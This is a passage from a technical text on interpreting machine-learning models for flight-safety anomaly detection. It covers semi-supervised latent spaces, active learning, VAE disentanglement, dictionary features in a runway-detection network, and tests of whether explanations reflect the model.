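The team trained RESAD with as few as 100 and as many as 1,000 labelled flights, out of 18,313 in the training set. It compared the results with those of three other models:

- DT-MIL, the recurrent network that scores every time step, which learns only from labelled flights.
- CCLP, the method of Kamnitsas and colleagues, which has the clustering term but no decoder.
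- An autoencoder with a classifier, which has a decoder but no clustering term.

All three semi-supervised models were much more accurate than DT-MIL, but RESAD was only slightly better than the other two. Most of the gain over DT-MIL seems to come from using unlabelled flights, since the model without the clustering term also achieved it. The reconstruction term had little effect on accuracy, but it mattered more when the team altered the recordings slightly to mislead the network. RESAD stayed the most accurate of the three in that test.

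An airline with few labels might not do as well as these experiments suggest. The team drew the same number of labelled flights from each class, so a set of 100 contained 25 control anomalies. An expert would need to review about 780 randomly chosen flights to find that many. The team also chose RESAD's loss weights with a validation set of about 6,100 flights, far more than the labelled flights used for training. It did not tune the competing models in the same way, which may account for some of RESAD's small lead.

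The models differed more in how they arranged the flights. To measure this, the team grouped the flights with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of a chosen number of group centres, recalculates the centres, and repeats until they settle. The team then used entropy to measure how mixed the true classes were in each group. Entropy is 0 for a group with only speed anomalies, 0.33 for one with 90% speed anomalies and 10% nominal flights, and 0.69 for an even mixture of the two.

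With more labels, the groups became purer in RESAD and CCLP but not in the autoencoder with a classifier. Although that model's classifier was nearly as accurate as RESAD's, one of its k-means groups contained both path and control anomalies, so good predictions do not guarantee useful neighbours. An analyst who looked up the neighbours of a flight with late flaps could easily have found approaches that strayed from the glide slope.

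Labelling the same number of flights in each class also distorts a simple count of labelled neighbours. With 1,000 labels, 250 of the roughly 590 control anomalies in the training set are labelled, compared with 250 of about 12,200 nominal flights. In a region of latent space where these two classes are equally common, an analyst would find about 21 labelled control anomalies for every labelled nominal flight. Weighting each neighbour by the number of flights its label represents would correct this.

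RESAD's classifier calculates its prediction from the flight's own 256 numbers, without looking up neighbours. Nearby flights usually receive similar predictions, but near a boundary between classes a small difference in position can change the result. The neighbours can provide separate evidence for or against a prediction, but they don't show how the classifier reached it.

### The flights between the clusters

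The team used k-means to form five groups, one more than the number of classes. In RESAD and CCLP, four groups each corresponded to a class, and the fifth contained the flights the classifier was least certain about. The team measured uncertainty with the entropy of the four class probabilities, which is highest when all four are equal.

The fifth group is informative because it coincided with the uncertain flights. Its existence alone is not a finding, since k-means returns as many groups as the user requests. In the autoencoder with a classifier, the fifth group did not coincide with the uncertain flights, which were scattered throughout the latent space.

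The clustering term probably explains why this group forms. If label propagation gives a flight a probability of 0.5 for "speed" and 0.5 for "nominal", the target is similarity to both classes, which would favor placing the flight between them during training.

RESAD's uncertain group contained 570 of the 6,105 test flights (about 9%), and CCLP's contained 1,350 (about 22%). The NASA researchers estimated that an hour of expert review yields about a dozen labels. At that rate, reviewing RESAD's group would take about 48 hours and CCLP's about 113.

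A smaller uncertain group helps only if the network correctly classifies the flights no longer in it. RESAD's uncertain group was less than half the size of CCLP's, but RESAD was only slightly more accurate. Some of the 780 flights that make up the difference may have moved into the wrong cluster, where nobody would think to check them. An airline could find out by having experts also review a random sample of flights from the class clusters.

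### Choosing which flights experts review

A flight between clusters can be a borderline case that stayed just inside an exceedance limit but otherwise resembles flights that crossed it, or it can be of a kind that the labels do not cover. In either case, the network is likely to learn more from an expert's label for that flight than from another label for an obvious speed anomaly. Choosing examples this way is called active learning, and researchers writing in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* present it as a way to separate real problems from false alarms without using too much of the experts' time.

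Memarzadeh and colleagues used the uncertain group to choose flights for review. Their system, SALAD, uses CCLP rather than RESAD. In each round, it selects M flights, taking a fraction α from the uncertain group and dividing the rest equally among the class clusters. The researchers start with α = 1, which takes every flight from the uncertain group, and gradually reduce it to 0.2 so that later rounds cover the whole latent space. With M = 40, four classes and α = 0.2, eight flights come from the uncertain group and eight from each class cluster.

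They compared this rule with random selection and with two others. One selects the flights with the highest entropy. The other, called BALD, runs the classifier several times with different neurons switched off and selects flights for which the resulting versions make confident but conflicting predictions.

When all four classes were known from the start, SALAD's clustering rule reached an average accuracy of 75% with 200 labels and more than 85% with 600. Always answering "nominal" would score 66.7%, so the gain is modest with 200 labels and more useful with 600. The clustering rule did slightly better on average than the alternatives.

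In a harder experiment, the network started with labels for five nominal flights and five speed anomalies, but none for path or control anomalies. It received ten new labels per round. The table shows how many rounds each rule took to reach a given accuracy in each class.

| Target | Clustering rule | BALD | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% in all three anomaly classes | Between 13 and 18 | Between 13 and 18 | 46 |
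| 75% for speed | 31 | Not reached in 80 | 44 |
| 75% for path | 59 | 30 | Not reached in 80 |
| 90% for control | 41 | 20 | Not reached in 80 |

BALD learned the hidden classes much faster, while the clustering rule did better on speed anomalies, which are common but hard to distinguish from nominal flights. Memarzadeh and colleagues suggest starting with BALD and switching to the clustering rule once the latent space has taken shape.

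These experiments simulated an expert who is always right by having the software reveal each selected flight's stored label. The researchers point out that real experts sometimes disagree about the same event. Disagreement is most likely for the borderline flights that these rules select. The hidden anomalies also had ready-made definitions, whereas an expert who meets a new problem first has to recognise that it is one.

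The encoder learns to separate the classes it knows, so it may place a new kind of event deep inside the nominal cluster rather than between clusters. This can happen when the event differs from nominal flights only in ways that did not help separate the known classes. Distance from a cluster is not a reliable warning either. The survey *Recent Advances in Anomaly Detection Methods Applied to Aviation* covers methods that assume normal flights lie near the centre of a cluster and anomalies lie far from any centre, and notes that this assumption causes trouble when anomalies form clusters of their own. RESAD's training groups the known anomalies into such clusters. Its developers propose combining distance with the reconstruction error and the classifier's uncertainty to detect flights that belong to no known class, but they left this for later work.

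### Drawing 256 dimensions on a flat page

Analysts usually see a latent space as a scatter plot, with one dot per flight and one colour per class. The NASA team made its plots with t-SNE, which converts the distances between flights in the full latent space into probabilities that any two are neighbours. It then moves the dots in two dimensions until they give similar probabilities. A setting called perplexity controls roughly how many neighbours count for each flight, and the team set it to 50.

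No method can preserve all the distances between points when it reduces 256 dimensions to two. At most three points can be equally far from one another on a plane, compared with 257 in 256 dimensions. If the centres of RESAD's four classes were all equally far apart, a flat picture would have to show some pairs as closer than others, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that late flaps resemble speed anomalies more than glide-path deviations.

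T-SNE prioritises keeping close neighbours together. Vanbrabant, Thys and colleagues (2026) note in *From Embeddings to Exploration* that this often produces visually clear clusters. The sizes of the clusters and the gaps between them are less reliable, because the method does little to preserve long distances and tends to spread out dense groups.

The NASA researchers knew of the problem, so they ran k-means on all 256 numbers instead of on the t-SNE plot. The k-means groups largely matched the islands in the plots of RESAD and CCLP, so the islands were not artefacts of t-SNE. This check confirms which flights belong together, but not how the plot arranges the groups. The uncertain group appears in the middle of the plot and seems to connect the others, but k-means does not test whether it lies between them in the full space. The researchers could have tested this by reporting the distances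 between the five group centres.

The researchers also plotted only the best of 20 training runs for each model, so an airline that trains the network once may get a less orderly plot. Its analysts can avoid most of these problems by using the plot only for an overview and calculating neighbours from all 256 numbers.

### Compact clusters do not show natural classes

Kamnitsas and colleagues start from the common assumption that examples in the same cluster belong to the same class, then add the requirement that all examples of a class form a single cluster. A network trained with this loss will produce compact clusters if it can, whatever classes the experts defined. A plot with four tight, separate clusters is therefore not safe evidence that approaches naturally come in four kinds.

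Suppose the path class includes approaches that were too high and approaches that were too low. These are opposite problems for a pilot, but the clustering term groups them together because they have the same label. A low approach could then have high approaches among its neighbours, and the pilot's instructor would receive the wrong past cases.

The team's data suggest that the classes are not the main way the flights differ. A t-SNE plot of the raw recordings showed several distinct groups, but none matched the four classes. The network had to rearrange the flights to make the classes stand out. The team wanted this, and it is useful for finding more events of a known kind, but the resulting clusters reflect the experts' definitions.

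Researchers look for natural groups by clustering flights without labels. *Flight Anomaly Detection via a Deep Hybrid Model* does this with QAR recordings of landings at Kunming and Chengdu. An autoencoder extracts features from the recordings, and the clustering method HDBSCAN groups flights where they are dense and leaves out isolated ones. In *Anomaly detection in airline routine operations using flight data recorder data*, the clusters also represent normal patterns, and experts review the flights outside them to decide which matter for safety. Groups found this way can reveal landing patterns that nobody had defined, but they may also reflect differences in airport or weather.

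Compact clusters show that the network can separate the classes. This separation is meaningful only if it holds for flights outside the training set, and RESAD's does, because the team measured purity on the test set.

### From a position to a parameter

If RESAD places an approach among the speed anomalies, the analyst still does not know when the speed was wrong or whether the throttle, flaps or wind caused it, because the 256 numbers combine all parameters over all 160 seconds.

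Flights can also be neighbours for irrelevant reasons. At 750 feet a minute, an aircraft takes 40 seconds to descend from 1,000 to 500 feet. The team filled the rest of each recording with data from before that descent, so more than half of a typical recording covers the earlier part of the approach. Two flights may be close partly because they made the same turn towards the runway. The analyst can check for this by plotting the flight's recorded curves with those of its neighbours. This takes little time for five neighbours and 19 parameters, but the analyst still has to judge which similarities matter.

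RESAD's developers acknowledge this limit and propose attributions as a next step, naming integrated gradients and SHAP. SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs by averaging each one's effect over many combinations of the others. An analyst could combine the two kinds of explanation by using the nearest nominal flight in latent space as the baseline for integrated gradients. The scores would then show which differences from a similar but normal approach led the classifier to predict "speed".

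More recent work builds the parameter scores into the model. *Explaining anomalies through semi-supervised Autoencoders* (Angiulli, Fassetti and colleagues, 2025) extends a semi-supervised autoencoder to explain each anomaly with a heat map that scores every feature based on the reconstruction error. RESAD has a decoder, so an analyst could calculate the same kind of error for each parameter and second. However, these errors would probably do little to explain the known anomalies, because RESAD learns to reconstruct all flights. Speed anomalies make up almost a quarter of them, so the decoder is trained to reconstruct many approaches that are too fast.

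The decoder may be more useful for exploring the space between two flights. Vanbrabant and colleagues built LAPEX, a system that does the same for image classifiers. The user selects two points in the latent space of a variational autoencoder and moves a slider between them. The system decodes each intermediate point into an image and shows how the classifier labels it, so the user can see what has to change in the image for the label to change. T-SNE cannot do this because it cannot map a point on the plane back to an input.

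Sixteen computer scientists tested LAPEX on pictures of digits and clothes. They were better at working out what would change a prediction with LAPEX than with a static t-SNE plot, though the static plot sometimes showed the boundaries between classes more clearly. With flights, an analyst could start at a speed anomaly, move towards its nearest nominal neighbour and watch the decoded airspeed curve until the classifier's prediction changed.

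LAPEX explores a classifier through a separate autoencoder, which Vanbrabant and colleagues warn does not faithfully represent the classifier's decisions. RESAD avoids this problem because its classifier and decoder take the same 256 numbers as input, so the probability at each point on the path is the classifier's own. The decoded curves are less certain. A point halfway between two real flights may not correspond to anything an aircraft can do, and encoding the decoded recording again might produce a different point in latent space and a different classification. The analyst can easily check for this by classifying the decoded recording, and a curve that fails the check should not go into a pilot's debriefing.

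## What the dimensions of a latent space stand for

An analyst may know that a flight lies among the speed anomalies without knowing what any of its latent numbers measures. To find out directly, the analyst can change one number, decode the altered vector and see how the decoded recording changes. If raising the seventh number makes the approach faster and changes nothing else, the analyst can label it "approach speed". Researchers often try this with variational autoencoders (VAEs), because a common claim is that their training can give each latent variable a separate meaning.

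### The price of a latent variable

An ordinary autoencoder turns a recording into a point. A VAE turns it into a probability distribution, usually a normal one with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each latent variable. During training, the network draws a random vector z from this distribution, and the decoder has to rebuild the recording x from it. Training maximises

L = E[ln p(x|z)] − β × KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

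The first term rewards an accurate copy. In the second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the flight's own distribution, q, lies from a fixed reference distribution, p, called the prior. The prior is normally a standard normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each latent variable then adds

½ × (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

A variable with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every flight has no penalty, but it is pure noise and gives the decoder no information. One with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 describes the flight precisely and has a penalty of 3.81. The weight β multiplies this penalty. When β is large, the encoder uses a variable only if it improves the copy enough to offset the penalty, and the rest revert to noise.

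A latent space is disentangled if each variable tracks one property of the data. Irina Higgins and colleagues, who introduced β in 2017, found that raising it improved disentanglement but made the copy worse. Their result suggests that a higher β would make a latent space easier to interpret.

In *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in High-Dimensional Flight Data Using Convolutional Variational Auto-Encoder*, Memarzadeh, Matthews and colleagues (2020) reported the opposite. Their data covered the first 60 seconds of 30,000 normal take-offs and 1,000 in which the airspeed dropped. They used only the airspeed curve and two latent variables so that they could plot the latent space directly and show the effect of β.

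With β at 0.001, normal and anomalous take-offs formed clearly separate groups in latent space. But the network also learned to reconstruct the anomalies in its training data, so poor reconstruction no longer reliably indicated an anomaly. With β at 0.5, the network reconstructed only the common pattern and detected anomalies much better, but the groups were no longer separate. This is probably because placing a flight's mean four units from the origin adds 8β to the loss, which is 0.008 at the lower weight and 4 at the higher one. A small gain in reconstruction accuracy can offset the first increase but not the second.

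The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because they rely on different meanings of "interpretable". The NASA team considered a latent space interpretable if normal and anomalous flights were visibly separated in it. Disentanglement means that each axis stands for one factor, such as speed or wind. A space can have either property without the other. The team did not test for disentanglement. It used β only to limit overfitting, and remarked that disentanglement is easy to check in images but much less clear in time series.

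A higher β does not always improve detection either. On a public benchmark from Yahoo, 0.001 worked best. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Flight Data Using Convolutional Variational Auto-Encoder* (Memarzadeh, Matthews and Avrekh, 2020), the journal version of the study, used 16 flight parameters and ten latent variables. In that setup, a β of 0.1 worked best, and higher values brought no improvement. When the team removed the anomalies from the training data, it lowered β to 0.001 because the network could no longer memorise them. An airline with training data free of anomalies might therefore avoid much of the trade-off, though the team did not examine whether anomalies would still form their own group in latent space.

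### Change one number, decode, encode again

Watching the decoded curves depends on the analyst's eye, and a change may be spread too thinly over the parameters to notice. Ezzahed, Chevrot and colleagues, in *Bringing Explainability to Autoencoding Neural Networks Encoding Aircraft Trajectories*, used the encoder to measure the change instead. They took the method from Leeb, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays*. It works as follows:

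1. Draw a random latent vector z from the prior.
2. Decode it into a trajectory and encode that trajectory again. Call the result h(z).
3. Replace variable j with a new random value, keep the others, then decode and encode again.
4. Record how far each variable k has moved between the two results.

Repeating this for many random vectors gives the latent response matrix:

M_jk² = ½ × average of (h_k(z with a new z_j) − h_k(z))²

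Suppose an analyst changes variable 1 from 0.5 to −0.7. After decoding and encoding, variable 1 has moved by −1.2, as intended, but variable 2 has also moved, by 0.6. This draw contributes 0.72 to the average for M₁₁² and 0.18 to the average for M₁₂².

Entries on the diagonal show whether a variable affects the trajectory. If the decoder ignores the variable, the trajectory stays the same and the entry is 0. If the new value always comes back unchanged, the entry is 1, because the squared difference between two independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2, and the formula halves this. Entries off the diagonal show how much changing one variable changes another.

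Decoding a changed latent vector and encoding the result can alter other variables because of how a VAE trains. The decoder has to rebuild the same recording from many noisy versions of its latent vector, so it learns to ignore small displacements. Decoding and re-encoding therefore tend to move a point back towards the region where real flights lie. If changing variable 1 creates a combination that no training flight had, moving the point back can change variable 2 as well.

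Cross-effects can occur because two latent variables together store one quantity. Leeb and colleagues give the example of a periodic quantity, which a VAE may store in two variables to keep it continuous. An aircraft's heading is periodic, since 359 degrees is next to 1 degree, and the two variables could act as coordinates on a circle. Changing either would then move the other by a similar amount, so an analyst should interpret them as a pair.

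### Four simple flows and the landings at Zurich

Ezzahed and colleagues first tried the matrix on artificial trajectories that arrive from four directions and meet at one point. The VAE took only longitude and latitude as input, with eight latent variables (numbered 0 to 7) and a β of 2. Variables 2 and 5 each had a response of 1.4 on the diagonal, and changing either one shifted the other by 0.3. No other entry exceeded 0.1. The trajectories formed four clusters, one per direction, when plotted on those two variables.

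They then used two months of landings on runway 14 at Zurich, each reduced to 100 equally spaced points with track angle, ground speed, altitude and time. Three variables were active this time. The table gives their responses, assuming its rows are the variables that were changed, as in the formula.

| Variable changed | Response of 2 | Response of 3 | Response of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
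| 3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.3 |

Changing variable 6 moves variable 3 almost as much as changing variable 3 itself does, so an analyst cannot treat variable 3 as independent. Changing variable 3 barely moves the other two variables, so the effect is asymmetric and does not look like Leeb and colleagues' periodic pair.

Several entries are above 1, the value for a variable that is recovered unchanged. Leaving out the factor of ½ would turn 1 into 1.41, which would fit the artificial data, but responses that spread more widely than the prior could also raise the entries. Ezzahed and colleagues do not comment on the values above 1. Comparing entries within one matrix is safer than reading them on a scale from 0 to 1.

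The matrix also does not show what each variable represents. Ezzahed and colleagues suggest that the features in the Zurich latent space may represent different approaches, but they do not establish what variable 2, 3 or 6 stands for. Their data contain no pitch, control or engine readings, so the variables could at most describe the aircraft's path and speed, not what the pilot did.

Ezzahed and colleagues call the off-diagonal entries "causal scores", a term that is easy to misread in a safety report. The cause is a change the analyst makes to one latent variable, and the effect is a change in another latent variable after decoding and encoding, so neither is an event in flight. The Zurich data could not have revealed causes of incidents because they excluded unusual manoeuvres such as holding patterns and the flight segments after a go-around (an abandoned landing). Even if one variable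 tracked wind and another ground speed, a high score between them could reflect a correlation in the training flights.

### Why the straight path can leave the sky

The same round trip helps with a problem from the previous section, which is that points between two real flights may decode to something no aircraft can do. A straight path between two flights can cross a region where the VAE saw no flights in training. If one group of aircraft joins the approach from the north and another from the east, a point halfway between the groups might decode to a blend of both routes, over ground that no arriving aircraft crosses. With cockpit data, the decoder might average two flap settings into one the lever does not have.

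Ezzahed and colleagues looked for these empty regions by computing h(z) − z, the displacement caused by the round trip, over a grid of points. They used the way these displacements converge to calculate mean curvature, which is high close to the training flights. On the artificial data, the map had four areas of high curvature, one for each flow. On the Zurich data, the straight path between two points crossed an area of low curvature, while a second, curved path stayed in areas of high curvature.

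They argue that the curved path gives more realistic trajectories. This is plausible, but they illustrate it with a plot and do not measure realism, for instance by checking turn rates or descent angles. Using the curved path may also address a slightly different question, because the path can pass through other kinds of flight and change properties that the two endpoints share.

### The same flights from different factors

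A response matrix with a full diagonal and no cross-effects would still not prove that the variables are meaningful. Suppose approaches vary in only two independent ways, airspeed (a) and wind (b), both scaled to a standard normal distribution. A VAE could store them as they are, or it could store two mixtures:

u = (a + b) / √2  and  v = (a − b) / √2

| Approach | a (airspeed) | b (wind) | u | v |
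|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Faster than usual | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Windier than usual | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 |

The mixtures u and v are also independent and normally distributed. A decoder that first converts them back into airspeed and wind produces exactly the same approaches, so no amount of flight data can show which pair is right. If the encoder recovers u and v accurately, their response matrix is perfect too. But an analyst who increased u would see airspeed and wind rise together, and might report a single factor called "fast approach in strong wind".

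Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that any set of two or more independent factors with a probability density can be completely mixed in infinitely many ways without changing their joint distribution. A method that uses only the data therefore cannot distinguish the original factors from the mixtures. It can recover the original factors only by relying on assumptions built into the model, or on properties of the data, that happen to favour them.

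Real networks do contain such assumptions, so the theorem doesn't settle whether VAEs find meaningful factors in practice. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of simple images whose true factors were known. They compared six methods, including the β-weighted VAE, each at six strengths with 50 random seeds per strength. (A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights.) The choice of method explained on average 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the seed. Models with a bad setting and a good seed often scored higher than models with a good setting and a bad seed.

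They also could not recognise the lucky runs without knowing the true factors, because measures such as reconstruction error were not a reliable guide. When they chose settings using one score on one dataset and tested them using a different score on another, the settings did at least as well as randomly chosen ones in only 54.9% of trials. The scores are also uncertain, because *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer follow-up, found that different scores do not always give consistent results on what counts as disentangled.

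These experiments used small artificial images, and results on flight recordings might be better or worse. The experiments still cast doubt on one step in the trajectory study. Ezzahed and colleagues set β to 2 "to ensure a disentangled representation", but β cannot ensure that, and they report no repeat runs with other seeds. An airline could at least retrain its VAE several times. A variable that seems to stand for approach speed is a weak basis for an explanation if it appears in only one of ten runs. Finding it in all ten would show that the result is stable, though all ten could share the same wrong mixture.

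### What labels and experiments add

Labels can settle the choice between a and u. If an analyst knows the wind for even a modest sample of approaches, plotting it against each latent variable shows whether one variable or several follow it. This tests only the labeled factors. A correlation in the encoder also doesn't establish that the decoder uses the variable, which may rise with the wind and have no effect on the decoded flight.

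Leeb and colleagues address this with a second matrix, which combines labels with interventions. They select examples that are identical except for one true factor, draw the new values of a latent variable only from those examples, and measure the response as before. If a variable encodes only wind, drawing its new values from approaches that differ only in airspeed will hardly change it.

Suppose an airspeed test gives responses of 0.9 and 0.1 for two latent variables, and a wind test gives 0.3 and 0.7. Leeb and colleagues' score adds the largest response of each variable and divides by the total:

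(0.9 + 0.7) / (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.7) = 0.8

With two factors, the lowest possible value is 0.5, so they rescale the result to between 0 and 1, which gives 0.6. For u and v, the four responses would be equal and the score would be 0. This matrix can therefore be used to detect the mixture, while the unlabelled one cannot.

Examples that differ in only one factor are hard to find in aviation, because any two recorded landings differ in several. A flight simulator could supply them by repeating an approach with the same control inputs and a different wind, but the analyst would then have to check that the names given to the dimensions also hold for real recordings. Locatello and colleagues also suggest weaker sources of help, including known groups of examples and the order of events in time. Airlines have both kinds of information. For example, they know which landings took place on the same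 runway within the same half-hour, and so probably in similar wind.

### A dictionary for runway pictures

Another useful assumption is sparsity, which means that only a few factors matter in any one example. In the table above, a fast approach can be described with one non-zero number using airspeed and wind, but needs two using u and v. If most approaches are unusual in at most one respect, a method that minimizes the number of non-zero numbers will select airspeed and wind.

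Valentin and colleagues applied this to a network that locates the corners of a runway in camera images taken on approach. It does not use flight recordings or predict safety events. The network is a vision transformer, which cuts each image into 256 patches and turns every patch into 384 numbers. Individual numbers in such networks often have no clear meaning, so the researchers looked for meaningful directions, each a fixed combination of all 384 numbers.

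They used K-SVD, a method that learns a dictionary of directions called atoms. It alternates between two steps. With the atoms fixed, it describes each patch with as few of them as it can, up to a limit. With those choices fixed, it adjusts the atoms to reduce the remaining error:

minimise ‖Z − DX‖², with at most 8 non-zero entries in each column of X

Z contains the numbers for each patch, D contains the dictionary's atoms, and X contains the amount of each atom in each patch. The dictionary had 512 atoms, and using eight per patch reproduced more than 90% of the variance in a held-out sample.

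The images came from a flight simulator, Google Earth Studio and two satellite map services. Valentin and colleagues used these four sources to sort the atoms without labelling them by hand. For each atom, they measured the share of patches in which it was active in each source, then divided the standard deviation of the four shares by their mean. An atom active in 4, 5, 5 and 6% of patches scores about 0.14, while one active in 16, 2, 1 and 1% scores about 1.27. They called atoms scoring below the median "content" and those above it "style". In the examples they show, content atoms respond to threshold markings, runway edges and the horizon, and style atoms to features such as rendering artefacts.

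Content atoms accounted for 82% of the reliance in the final part of the network, which turns patches into runway corners. Valentin and colleagues calculated reliance by multiplying an atom's weight in that final part by its average activity. The 82% is weaker evidence than it sounds, because average activity already favours content atoms. Suppose a content atom is active in 5% of patches from all four sources, and a style atom in 5% of patches from only one. Their averages are 5% and 1.25%, so equal weights would still put 80% of the reliance on the content atom. Real style atoms are not all confined to one source, but comparing the 82% with the share under equal weights would show how much of it is due to the network's weights.

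The figure also did not distinguish a better network from a worse one. A version that Valentin and colleagues trained from scratch relied 80% on content atoms, yet its median error on test images was 3.2 pixels, compared with 1.9 for the version that started from a pretrained model. They acknowledge that reliance on content cannot explain this difference in error.

### Checking for a runway with 34 atoms

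Valentin and colleagues then built a monitor that uses only the active atoms to decide whether the network has found what it needs in an image. The monitor adds up the positive weights of the active atoms on its list and compares the sum with a threshold. If no listed atoms are active, it rejects the image by default. A penalty on the weights kept the list to an average of 34 of the 512 atoms, and 78% of those listed were content atoms.

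The monitor reached an AUROC of 0.96, meaning that a randomly chosen image with a runway scored higher than one without in 96% of comparisons. However, the dataset was artificial, because the researchers made the negative examples by cropping the same pictures so that all four runway corners lay outside the frame. The result shows that the monitor can usually detect when the runway is missing, which is much easier than detecting that the network has mistaken a taxiway for a runway or misread a runway in fog. The AUROC also doesn't give the number of false alarms at any particular threshold, which a crew would care about.

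The monitor does have an advantage over one that only reports an unusual input, because an engineer can see which atoms were missing. Valentin and colleagues want to offer EASA this kind of evidence about how a network represents a situation. Its value depends on the labels "content" and "style", which depend on the four sources. If all four show clear skies, an atom that responds to clear skies will count as content. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They leave to later work whether the atoms stay stable across retraining and what happens when atoms are removed one at a time.

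### Dictionaries for time series

The closest equivalents for time series use sparse autoencoders, which learn a dictionary and the amounts of each atom by gradient descent. *Dissecting Chronos* (2026) applied them to Chronos, a forecasting model pretrained on many kinds of series, and is by its own account the first such study of a general time-series model. Features for frequency appeared in the early layers, while the features that mattered most to the forecasts detected changes and appeared in the middle of the encoder. A flight network could plausibly contain similar features, such as one for a sudden increase in the rate of descent.

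Newer versions are designed to account for time explicitly. *TSAE* (2026) adds time-series structure to the sparse autoencoder. It also proposes judging a feature by its purity, by how well it matches a physical quantity and by how much the forecast changes when a researcher alters the feature. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) applies the approach to medical recordings, which, like flight data, come from several sensors and contain rare, serious events.

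There is also evidence that such a dictionary may sometimes be unnecessary. One reason to learn more atoms than a network has dimensions is superposition, where the network packs extra features into overlapping directions. *Superposition Is Not Necessary* (2026) looked for this in a small forecasting transformer by varying the dictionary size and altering features, and found no sign of it. The paper also cites a finding that sparse autoencoders extract seemingly interpretable features even from untrained transformers. A feature that looks like "late flare" on a plot could therefore reflect patterns in the recordings rather than anything the network learned.

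Valentin and colleagues chose a transformer partly because every internal vector of a convolutional network mixes information from across its receptive field. In the temporal convolutional networks common in flight safety, a dictionary atom could therefore become active well after the evidence for it, as a peak in a class activation map can.

An airline could still compare sources in this way, with airports in place of image providers. A feature for a late flare should be active at all of them, while one that is active only at Bristol might reflect the runway-heading shortcut. But it might also reflect a real hazard of that runway, and sorting by activation rates would label it as style in either case. Someone who knows the airport has to look at the flights to tell which it is.

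## Testing whether an explanation reflects the model

Someone who knows the airport can judge whether a feature makes sense, but a sensible feature may still have played no part in the network's prediction. Suppose the network flags the invented landing as hard and the explanation marks the push on the control column from eight to six seconds before touchdown. The explanation is faithful if the network relied on that push. The touchdown acceleration separately determines whether the landing was hard. Whether the push made it hard is a question about the aircraft that we can't answer by examining the network.

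| What really happened | Did the network rely on the push? | Was the landing hard? | Did the push cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network recognised the runway from the heading, and the push steepened the descent | No | Yes | Yes |
| The network reacted to the push, but a good flare followed and the aircraft touched down at 1.2 g | Yes | No | No |
| The network reacted to the push, but a gust just before touchdown caused the impact | Yes | Yes | No |

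The explanation looks the same in all three cases. When the network has actually used the heading, an instructor who checks the recording will find the push and accept the explanation without discovering the shortcut. Checking more landings would not help, so researchers test faithfulness by changing the input, the network or the training data.

### Deleting the highlighted seconds

If the network relied on the marked seconds, removing them should change its answer. With a recording of the last 60 seconds, the test works as follows:

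1. Run the network on the complete recording. The probability of "hard" is 0.95.
2. Replace the three marked seconds with neutral values and run the network again. Suppose the probability falls to 0.60.
3. Do the same for each of the 57 other three-second windows. Suppose the average result is 0.90, and two windows lower the probability further than the marked one did.

The fall to 0.60 would mean little without the comparison in step 3, because almost any damage to the input can lower a high confidence score. The marked window ranks third of 58, and a window chosen at random would rank at least that high about one time in twenty. One landing is weak evidence, so the analyst has to repeat the test on many landings.

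Comparing probabilities can also hide an effect, which comparing logits avoids. When the probability of "hard" falls from 0.95 to 0.60, its odds are divided by about 13. If the probability had started at 0.999, dividing the odds by the same factor would lower it only to 0.987, and the marked seconds would seem irrelevant.

Many studies delete one time step at a time and compare two orders of deletion. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, use this score:

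score = average over i of (p after deleting the i lowest-scoring steps − p after deleting the i highest-scoring steps)

The score runs from −1 to 1, and a positive value means that the steps with high attributions mattered more to the network.

A class activation map can fail a deletion test even though its arithmetic is exact, because in a causal network a peak can come later than the rows that produced it. Deleting only the rows under the peak would then leave those earlier rows in place. A fairer test would delete them too, and compare the effect with that of deleting equally long windows elsewhere.

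A deletion test must also specify what replaces the deleted values. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) describes a test on a network's internal representation of each stretch of signal, using three replacements: zeros, equal weights for all concepts, and the training-data average for that position. Random and reversed rankings serve as controls.

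### Deletions that no aircraft could fly

Replacing part of a flight recording with neutral values can produce an impossible flight. If developers have rescaled every parameter so that its average is zero, replacing rows with zeros sets the height to its average, which might be 375 feet for the last minute of an approach. In the invented landing, the aircraft would climb about 250 feet in one second, stay level, and then drop 305 feet in one second. The network was not trained on such flights, so the jumps themselves may change its prediction.

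Random windows do not fully correct for this. Halfway through the recording, the aircraft is near 375 feet, so the same edit hardly changes the recorded height. Windows near touchdown would therefore seem more important whatever the network had learned.

A better replacement is a segment from a normal flight. The analyst finds a normal landing, the donor, with a similar height, speed and flap setting just before the marked window. The donor's rows then replace the window for all parameters together, so that pitch, vertical speed and height stay consistent. Repeating the edit with twenty donors shows how much the result depends on the choice of donor. The analyst also needs to use donor segments when replacing the control windows.

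This only reduces the problem. A donor descending at a steady 720 feet a minute would be just 6 feet above the invented aircraft when the original recording resumes, five seconds before touchdown. But the descent would suddenly steepen to 950 feet a minute, and a donor pitch of 2.5 degrees would drop to 1.0. The analyst can smooth the join, but the steep descent after the window results from the push inside it. Replacing the rest of the flight would delete far more than the explanation marked.

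### Randomising the weights

Another test keeps the flight data fixed and alters the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of image networks with random ones, layer by layer from output to input, and recomputed the explanation after each change. If an explanation stays the same, it cannot depend on what the network learned.

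Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works backward through the network, hardly changed. Its pictures resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without training.

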